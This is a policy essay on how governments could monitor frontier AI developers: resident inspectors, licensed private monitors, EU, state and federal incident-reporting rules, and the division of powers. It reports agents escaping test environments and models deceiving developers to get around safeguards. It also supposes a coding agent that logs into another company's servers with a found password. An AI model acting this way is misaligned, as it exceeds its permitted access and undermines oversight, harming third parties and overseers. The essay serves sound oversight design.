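Resident inspectors would avoid several weaknesses of the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in. The company could not remove them after an unwelcome finding, and they could report what they saw to a public agency without its permission. An NRC-style access rule would let them speak to any engineer they chose. They could also observe internal deployment, where much of the evidence stays inside the company.

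Ball observes that developers change their models almost weekly, and he would therefore regulate the whole company, including the models that only its staff use. His observation also supports using resident inspectors, though he does not make that argument himself. An annual audit is poorly suited to such frequent changes, whereas inspectors who were on site all year could see a risky change when it happened and ask who had approved it.

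Resident inspectors would check that the developer's own monitoring worked, follow up a sample of serious alerts and find out why staff had closed the others. They could not read every alert from the public's use of a model, because that might take hundreds of reviewers.

Pay is a smaller obstacle to public inspection than it first appears. Suppose an agency put a team of 20 inspectors in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord. If each team had eight engineers at $1 million a year, the figure Thomas uses, and twelve investigators and security specialists at $250,000, the six teams would cost $66 million a year. The law would have to allow such salaries, but Congress already lets the OCC charge banks for its budget and pay more than the ordinary civil service does. This weakens Thomas's case for a private body, although even the OCC pays far less than a frontier developer.

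Inspectors' expertise would be harder to maintain, because those who leave research may be out of date within a year or two. Some inspectors could come on short assignments from universities or national laboratories. Inspectors could also answer many useful questions without knowing the latest research, such as whether anyone reviewed an alert or who switched off a safeguard. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees would invent the tools that oversight needs. They may be right, but an agency could buy the tools from private companies and still employ the people who use them.

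Inspectors who could see several developers' research would attract spies, as a single industry body would. Keeping the records on the developers' own systems would again limit the risk. Customers' conversations need stricter protection, because a government official who reads them is a greater threat to privacy than an outside researcher who does. Inspectors should normally work from alerts that omit users' names, and should need separate legal authority to identify a user. These limits would also make it harder for a president to use the inspectors against political opponents.

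People who share an office for years also tend to see problems the same way. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years, and federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they join a bank they examined. AI inspectors should probably move more often than NRC inspectors, although each move would increase the risk of one company's secrets reaching another and would lose some of what the inspector had learned about the first company. A second team outside the company would help by reading and challenging the inspectors' notes.

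### When to use each

Licensed monitors are the better choice if many companies need oversight and the harm happens often enough to measure. The thousands of businesses that build products on frontier models fit this description. If their AI agents make unauthorised payments, for example, a government could compare monitors' results within a year and drop the worst one, whose clients could switch to another. The government should assign the monitors or at least run its own tests on their clients. Clark and Hadfield suggested that licensed monitoring could start with voluntary industry efforts, and California's law could be that start if a duty to hire an IVO follows.

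Resident inspectors suit the few developers at the frontier better, because a single failure there could be catastrophic and the early evidence is likely to be inside the company. Inspectors need a legal right of access, competitive pay and an agency that will act on the problems they report, even when doing so is expensive for the developer. If the agency cannot recruit enough inspectors, the next best option would be licensed monitors that it assigns and that report directly to it.

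Neither arrangement works unless the government can judge the quality of the monitoring. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that officials would still need technical staff and steady funding to supervise private regulators, and they cite the inadequate oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. A government that did not want to commit to either arrangement yet could start by placing a few inspectors at each frontier developer, where they would learn enough about the work to judge private monitors later.

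## What public authorities can already require

Resident inspectors would need a legal right to work inside a frontier AI developer, and none of the United States, the European Union or Britain has created one. Some authorities can compel a developer to hand over information and fine it if it refuses. Others test models only with the developer's consent, and would have to stop if the developer withdrew it.

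### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has the widest powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model, while national authorities oversee most others. The AI Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

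The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

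The Act does not turn "undue delay" into a number of days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice does. A company that signs the code agrees to send the AI Office a first report within:

- 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

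Signatories also give the Office a safety report on each of these models, and update it at least every six months for their most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in other ways.

If the reports leave questions open, the Office can go further in stages:

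1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the programming interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market.
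4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading answers. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, so refusal would be expensive even for a frontier developer. A panel of 60 scientists advises the Office and can send it a formal alert that prompts an evaluation. But the Act does not schedule regular inspections or give the Office live data. The Office's staff must learn that something might be wrong before they can use most of these powers.

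### What the EU has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

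The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking a reply is optional. According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request from the Office about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 also allows a fine for failing to comply with a request.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were responsible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from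 the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

Her account shows a weakness in incident reporting that a shorter deadline would not fix. The clock starts when the company learns of the problem, so a company that monitors badly may report late, or never, without missing the deadline. The Office's question about monitoring after release may therefore be more useful than its questions about particular incidents.

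*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers incidents during tests. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted this, but said the rules would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

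The Act partly supports the official, because the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But it defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit well with an agent that breaks out and attacks another company. The Commission would have a stronger case with models already on sale. A model that its developer uses only internally may fall outside the Act altogether.

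Virkkunen said the Commission could open formal investigations next. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fines or restrictions under these powers, so nobody knows how quickly it could get a dangerous model withdrawn.

Authorities can act faster under older laws. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks. But a data protection authority can act only on breaches of data protection law, and a model might help someone design a weapon without breaching that law.

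### Reports to American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and every three months they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

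The quarterly summaries give California a regular view of internal use, which Europe's law may not provide. The incident reports are less useful than they sound, because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the European code would give the developer five days to report the theft. SB 53 would not require a report, because it counts the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is deception by a model. The developer must report it, even if nobody is hurt, when the model deceives the developer to get around safeguards, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

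Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps when a developer has missed a problem or does not want to report it. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that and would probably worry more about the publicity.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators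 removed this provision.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could discover an incident that a developer failed to report, though possibly many months late. The other two states' reporting rules do not make such a discovery likely. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also concern private assessors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

### Testing by agreement in Washington and London

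On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes.

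Some officials had compared an early version of the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. But the order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but did not reveal the tests or when companies would start using them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still secret. The government has good reasons to hide test questions about hacking, but less reason to hide the rules. Without the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that claims to have cooperated gave the government access for a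 day or a month.

CAISI, NIST's testing centre, is in a similar legal position. It can buy or download a public model as anyone can, but needs the developer's agreement to see an unreleased one, internal logs or a version without safeguards. NIST now seems to call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October it worked with the NSA and CISA on ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act without instruction during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and telling the government.

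Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on agreements. It is part of a government department, and Parliament has not given it power to demand a model, question a developer's staff or delay a release. The Information Commissioner can compel answers and order a company to stop unlawful processing of personal data, but that power has the same limits as the Italian one.

Voluntary testing still has advantages. Developers have fixed faults that CAISI and the British institute found, without either body having to win a court case first. Government testers can also work with classified information about weapons. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testers. But developers can decline to be tested, including those with the most to hide, and those that agree mostly offer access around the time of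 release.

Federal agencies have some power to compel companies, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June. The Federal Trade Commission can demand records when it suspects a company of deceiving consumers. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Democrats who will lead them from January have promised to investigate AI companies. These powers can all uncover what went wrong in a particular case, but none of them provides routine supervision.

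### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make much of this a legal duty. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It would divide developers into three tiers, each of which would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model |
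| Large | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register, follow a published safety framework, pay for an annual audit, and report on internal use every three months |
| Very large | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment |

Developers would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security once they reasonably believed that a critical incident had occurred, and 24 hours to tell the police if lives were at risk. The definition of a critical incident is broader than California's and includes any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anybody is hurt.

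The IVO is the closest thing to a continuous monitor in any of these laws or bills. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay or edit bad news. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

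The developer would still choose its IVO, but the bill makes leniency risky for the IVO. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the IVO's licence if the models it verified failed to meet the required level of safety. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not adopt.

This is a much tougher standard than the one FINRA faces, but it depends on a vague test. Under the bill, risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe. An IVO would have to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree. A very useful model could also pass with a risk that the public would never accept.

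The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. A developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day per violation, compared with $1 million for most other violations. The bill would also prevent other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds, so an administration could not use export controls instead.

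*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. This criticism is mostly fair. A "catastrophic" event is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model helped with hundreds of smaller thefts, they would not meet this threshold, though the government could still fine the model's developer for failing to follow its own safety framework.

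The bill also appears inconsistent about redactions. One clause lets developers redact the annual audit before sending it to the Under Secretary, while another seems to require them to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress should require the unredacted copy, because the Under Secretary cannot check whether developers redacted the audit honestly without seeing what they removed.

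The July version would override state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, removing much of the states' role. State attorneys general could still request the federal reports and sue to enforce the Act. In November Trahan outlined a new version that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but she has not published its text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in the subject but uncertain timing, since Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president.

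Even if the bill passed quickly, monitoring would take time to begin. If the bill became law in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due that September. If the first IVO got its licence three months later, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO.

Other bills would give powers to different agencies. Gottheimer's would require the NSA to review models before release, but would let a developer release a model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. Ted Lieu's would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast notes that Lieu's bill covers only systems that developers offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, where several of this year's escapes began.

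### What each authority sees

| Authority | What it learns | How soon | Can it stop a deployment? | Can it rely on a private monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents, safety reports and answers to its questions | 2 to 15 days for incidents, under the code | Yes, in the EU | Yes, it can appoint independent experts |
| California | Critical incidents and summaries of internal risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; summaries every three months | No express power | No formal role for one in SB 53 |
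| New York, from 2027 | Critical incidents | 72 hours | No express power | No formal role for one |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Results of independent audits, if it receives them | Yearly | No power reported | Yes, for the audit |
| CAISI and its federal partners | Whatever developers agree to show | Mostly around release | No | Only with access the developer allows |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever developers agree to show | Mostly around release | No | Only with access the developer allows |
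| Commerce Department, if the FRONTIER Act passes | Critical incidents, audits, IVO reports and summaries of internal risk | 72 hours for incidents; IVO reports at least every six months | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, a licensed IVO |

No authority in the table has a continuous view of how people use a deployed model. The AI Office comes closest. It can ask about a developer's monitoring at any time and can demand access to the model, but it has to decide when to look. The six auditors due under the White House Accord will not give the American government a continuous view either, because they report to the companies' boards.

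The AI Office could probably get much closer to a continuous view without a new law. It could appoint independent experts under Article 92 to run planted tests over several months, then use Article 91 to find out which ones the developer's monitoring had caught. The Commission would learn how much it could trust the incident reports it already receives, though a developer might argue that the exercise went beyond an evaluation of the model.

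## Dividing powers between the monitor and the regulator

The EU's AI Office can force a developer to answer its questions, but it has to suspect a problem before it asks. A private monitor that saw alerts every day would learn of problems sooner, but it could not force anyone to act. Combining the two would require deciding who writes the rules, who keeps the records and who can stop a dangerous service. In the United States, the Constitution determines part of this division of powers.

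### How much power a private body can hold

Congress cannot give a private body unsupervised governmental power. This limit is called the private nondelegation doctrine, and the leading early case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Under a 1935 law, the producers of most of the country's coal could agree with a majority of miners on working hours and wages that bound every other mine. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement because it put some companies under the control of their competitors.

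Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law that divided the work differently. Boards of coal producers used their expertise to propose minimum prices, and a federal commission decided whether to approve, reject or change them.

The Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a private non-profit that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a subsidy program. The non-profit must follow the commission's rules, and anyone unhappy with one of its decisions can ask the commission to review it afresh.

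The most useful court cases for AI oversight come from horse racing, because Congress copied the securities model there. A 2020 law had a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC could not question the Authority's policy choices. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to second-guess it. Congress then let the FTC rewrite the Authority's rules, as the SEC can rewrite FINRA's, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that this fixed the problem with rulemaking.

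The courts still disagree about enforcement. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's enforcement powers in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* because the FTC has the final say. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* notes that in an earlier ruling the same court cited the FTC's ability to limit overly broad records demands and reverse the Authority's decisions.

In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the same powers. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) objected that the Authority can open an investigation, search a stable and fine its owner before the FTC has any say. If the owner settles, the FTC may never review the case. He compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts pull drivers over and ticket them, with the police department and the mayor reviewing the fines.

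The federal government asked the Supreme Court in August to take up the Fifth Circuit case. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority watches a video of the race and reaches a decision, and the FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself. On this view, the Authority has only made a recommendation.

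The example works because the video contains nearly all the evidence. An investigation of an AI developer would be more like the search of the stable. By the time a public agency reviewed the result, the developer would have opened its files and perhaps delayed a product. A designer should therefore plan for the Fifth Circuit's view, especially since a developer based in Texas could bring its challenge there. The agency could receive notice of each investigation and have the power to stop it, redirect it or take it over. Duncan stressed that the FTC could not countermand the Authority's decisions, so giving the agency that power would probably answer much of his objection. The burden would be small, since the agency would rarely need to use the power.

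FINRA lost part of a case in 2024, when the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled that it could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that expulsion would have closed the business because membership is compulsory. The majority was less worried about other penalties, since "fines can be returned" and censures rescinded (quoted in Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*). FINRA changed its rules, and a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner.

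Suspending an AI model is harder to undo than a fine but easier to undo than an expulsion. The developer can put the model back online, but some of its customers may have moved to a competitor by then. A private monitor that could suspend a whole service on its own authority would be taking a serious legal risk.

### The objection that the whole model is unconstitutional

Some critics think no amount of supervision would be enough. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market litigation group, Zac Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a copy for AI would be too. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires officials with real executive power to be appointed through a process that involves the president or Congress, and FINRA's officers enforce federal law without having gone through it.

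His objection became stronger on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the decision lets the president remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Thomas prefers a private board for this reason. But if the president must control everyone who exercises executive power, a board he cannot control is a poor choice to hold that power. Thomas's board is especially vulnerable to this objection because its rules would legally bind developers.

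The courts have not gone as far as Morgan. The Fifth Circuit held that the Appointments Clause does not apply to the Horseracing Authority because the Authority is not part of the government. In *Alpine*, the court did not rule on the merits of whether the Clause applied to FINRA, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Alpine had argued that FINRA must lose whether it was a private body with too little supervision or a public one whose officers had not been properly appointed.

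Congress could accidentally turn a private AI monitor into a public one by having the government appoint its board to protect it from the industry. Under a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, a corporation counts as part of the government if Congress created it by special law for governmental purposes and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

It could also deliberately make the body a public one. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints its members, fees from companies and brokers fund it, and it can pay far more than the civil service. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and made its members easier to remove, but let it continue. The board is close to a counterexample to Thomas's claim that Congress gives such advantages only to SROs.

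Kevin Frazier's analysis is less sweeping than Morgan's. According to his abstract on Legal Theory Blog, the argument for delegating regulatory authority to private experts is serious because the government lacks expertise and speed. But he calls the argument incomplete because its supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or how self-regulation has repeatedly failed.

The Cato Institute would divide powers according to how coercive they are. A private body could test, audit and publish standards fairly freely, but an agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to compel disclosure. Cato applies the same rule to penalties and suspensions in its plan for several specialized bodies. Joseph Hoefer, who works for an advocacy firm, reached a similar conclusion in the Washington Examiner. He would also end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress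 renewed it.

The best reply to Morgan is to have properly appointed officials make the coercive decisions, because the private body then has much less power for anyone to challenge, however courts eventually classify FINRA.

### The powers one by one

The monitor should draft most of the rules, because its staff would know which logs developers keep and which alerts turn out to be false. But it could write rules that suit its members, so the supervising agency needs the power to write rules too.

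Only the agency should approve rules. Speed matters most for the tests themselves, which may change every few months. The agency could approve a general rule that developers must pass current tests of, say, resistance to cyber misuse, and then have five working days to block each new version of the tests. A court might ask whether each update was in effect a new rule, so the general rule would have to limit what the tests could require.

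Users have reason to prefer that a private monitor hold their conversations, since a government could use them for other purposes. But a regulator that sees only what the monitor chooses to send cannot check the monitor's work. The regulator should therefore automatically receive the time and type of every serious alert and have the right to demand the rest. The Council on Foreign Relations experts point out that tests of a frontier model would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which FINRA's examinations never do. Such findings need different treatment, and the government already has secure places to keep them.

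The monitor should order most fixes, since it will understand the fault first. If it orders a stricter filter, the agency can cancel the order the next day with little lasting harm. An order to retrain a model could require months of work, and an order to delete one could be impossible to undo, so the agency should issue both.

The agency should hold the power of suspension, both for the legal reasons above and because a public official should answer for cutting off a hospital or power company that relies on the model. The objection is that agencies are slow, particularly at night. An agency could address this by keeping an official on duty with authority to issue short suspension orders. The monitor could also stop a single session or account under a rule the agency approved beforehand.

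The case for giving the power to the agency is even stronger for fines. They are rarely urgent, and if the monitor could impose them, it might seem to be punishing its members' rivals. The monitor should recommend a penalty and supply the evidence. The agency may have to ask a court to impose some fines, because the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud.

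A developer that disputes a finding should first ask the monitor to reconsider, because many disputes will be about technical mistakes. The agency should then decide the matter from scratch, and a federal court should make the final decision. Cato suggests that Congress set deadlines in advance for the agency's review, name the court, and decide whether a model can stay in use with extra safeguards during the appeal. Without such rules, a developer could keep a risky model in use for years by appealing.

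The monitor should not examine itself. The agency should read the monitor's closed cases, plant test alerts to see whether the monitor's staff notice them, and be able to punish neglect. Somebody also has to examine the agency, and the natural candidates are its inspector general and Congress's Government Accountability Office.

| Power | Monitor | Supervising agency | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
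| Writing rules | Drafts rules and updates tests | Can request, amend or write a rule | Public comment |
| Approving rules | None | Approves rules and can block test updates | Fixed deadlines |
| Holding data | Keeps alerts and case files | Gets the time and type of serious alerts, and can demand the rest | Users' names stay with the developer or customer until a lawful request |
| Ordering fixes | Orders fixes that are easy to reverse | Can cancel or tighten those orders, and alone can order retraining or deletion | Quick review |
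| Suspending a deployment | Can stop one session or account under an approved rule | Can suspend a feature or a whole model | Short orders expire |
| Fining | Recommends a fine | Decides, or asks a court | The money does not go to the monitor |
| Hearing appeals | Reconsiders its own findings once | Decides afresh | A federal court has the last word |
| Examining the monitor | Must open its files | Inspects, tests and punishes it | The inspector general reviews the agency's work |

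### Prompting a monitor that writes no rules

A private body can satisfy its supervisor by writing one adequate set of rules and then doing nothing more. Thomas thinks this would be its best strategy unless somebody pressured it. Existing law offers two ways to apply that pressure.

In electricity, the federal regulator, FERC, can order the private reliability body to propose a standard but cannot write one itself. The people who understand the grid therefore write the standards, but they can also stall by submitting weak drafts.

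The SEC can instead amend an SRO's rules directly. The SRO then can't delay the change, but the SEC has to draft and justify it. An agency that knew less about AI than the developers might write a bad rule or, more likely, not write one at all.

Thomas would combine the two. The supervisor could request a rule by a statutory deadline and put its own rule into force if the response was inadequate. Suppose the supervisor asks for a rule within 90 days on reporting cases where agents enter outside computer systems. The SRO submits a draft that lets each developer decide which entries are significant enough to report. The supervisor can reject it and publish its own version for comment. The SRO knows this when it starts drafting, so it has a good reason to propose a stricter rule.

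The threat works only if the supervisor could write a decent rule itself. It should probably prepare an outline while it waits, so that the SRO cannot assume it will accept a weak draft for lack of an alternative.

A politicized supervisor could also use its requests to take over the drafting. Thomas would therefore require public comment on the requests, reasons for each decision, review by the courts, and limits on the subjects the supervisor's edits could cover. Those limits should still allow edits on any subject within the SRO's remit. In the horse-racing case, Texas argued that the FTC's power to rewrite rules was too limited to give the agency real control. Texas lost because the statute also let the FTC act more generally to further the law's purposes.

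The electricity model might be harder to defend if a court applied the Fifth Circuit's 2022 reasoning, since FERC cannot rewrite a standard. But FERC can reject one on broad public-interest grounds, which the FTC originally could not do with the horseshoe rule. An AI statute could avoid the question by letting the regulator rewrite standards.

### Choosing the supervisor

The supervisor would do much more than approve rules. Thomas's list of its duties also includes vetting the board's members, hearing appeals, approving the budget, examining and punishing the SRO, deciding which developers have to join, and setting the rules for open-weight models. These tasks require expertise in both AI and supervising a private regulator, and no existing agency has both.

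The SEC has reviewed the rules and disciplinary decisions of self-regulatory organizations (SROs) for decades, and it could reuse many of its existing procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations experts think a body that reports to the SEC could be reasonable. But the SEC lacks people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and it lacks the security clearances to handle the answer, so it would have to rely on the SRO's opinion on the most important questions.

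CAISI has the opposite problem, because its staff already test frontier models but it has no regulatory powers. It is part of NIST, which sets standards but does not enforce them. Thomas would move CAISI's testing and coordination work into a new supervisor within the Commerce Department and leave its work on standards and foreign models at NIST. One objection is that Commerce exists largely to promote American industry. Another is that developers may be less candid with testers who can punish them, though this would matter less once the law required developers to cooperate.

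A new independent agency would have no mission competing with AI safety. Thomas thinks it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. After *Slaughter*, it would also lack the main attraction of independence. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts gave the Federal Reserve as an example of an office that does not necessarily exercise executive power. An agency that could fine a company and suspend its model would have little chance of qualifying.

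Thomas also rejects several other candidates. For example, he thinks that the FTC has too much political baggage and that committees of several agencies have proved cumbersome.

A strengthened CAISI seems the best of the three, because it would be easier to teach AI experts to supervise an SRO than to build a team of AI experts at the SEC. The SEC could lend CAISI examiners for the first few years. This choice depends on Congress giving CAISI real powers and a steady budget. If Congress only added supervision to CAISI's present duties, the SRO would soon know far more than CAISI and probably end up directing it.

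Whichever agency Congress chose, the president could pressure it to punish a hostile company or ignore a friendly one's violations. A private board outside his control would help protect the monitor's findings, but it could not make the agency act on them. Written reasons for declining a referral, which the Stanford case showed to be necessary, should therefore go to the agency's inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress. Temporary suspensions should also expire unless the agency can defend them at a hearing.

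The supervisor would also affect how other countries saw the scheme. Frazier suggests that foreign governments may accept an independent system more readily than one run solely by the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations experts expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry. Both views are plausible, and a credible public supervisor would do more to ease reluctance about an industry-funded American body than about a system run solely by the US government.

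### An agent enters another company's servers

Suppose a developer, Rowan, provides a coding agent to an accounting firm. The agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to log in to a payroll company's servers without permission. Rowan's monitoring program sends an alert to the outside monitor.

Under current California law, Rowan would probably not have to report this, because nobody was hurt. A better system would count the reporting deadline from when the program recorded the alert. If the deadline ran from when a reviewer decided the alert was serious, a monitor could take a long time to review alerts and still meet every deadline.

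| Deadline | Who is told | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, 3 p.m. Tuesday | Rowan's security desk, the supervisor's duty officer and the payroll company | Which system the agent entered, whether it is still active, and whether anyone has confirmed the alert |
| One day, 2 p.m. Wednesday | The supervisor, the accounting firm and other developers | A first written account for the supervisor, the basic facts for the firm, and a technical warning without names for the developers |
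| One week, 2 p.m. the next Tuesday | The supervisor and the public | Separate reports from Rowan and the monitor on the cause, the damage and who read each alert, with a short public notice |

The payroll company needs to be told within an hour because only it can change the stolen password and check what the agent copied. The accounting firm can wait a little longer. If someone there had told the agent to break in, an early warning would give that person time to delete the evidence, so the supervisor should be able to delay the firm's notice further.

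Rowan has to stop the agent's session and preserve its records at once. If Rowan's security desk does not answer within 15 minutes, the monitor can stop that session itself under a rule the supervisor approved in advance. The monitor cannot shut down the service for anyone else.

By 4 p.m., the monitor has found the same behaviour in agents working for three other customers. The duty officer can now suspend all of Rowan's agents from using outside systems for up to 72 hours, while leaving its ordinary chatbot running. A longer suspension would need a senior official's signature and written reasons, and Rowan would be entitled to a prompt hearing. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to set a lower threshold for short, narrow orders such as this one.

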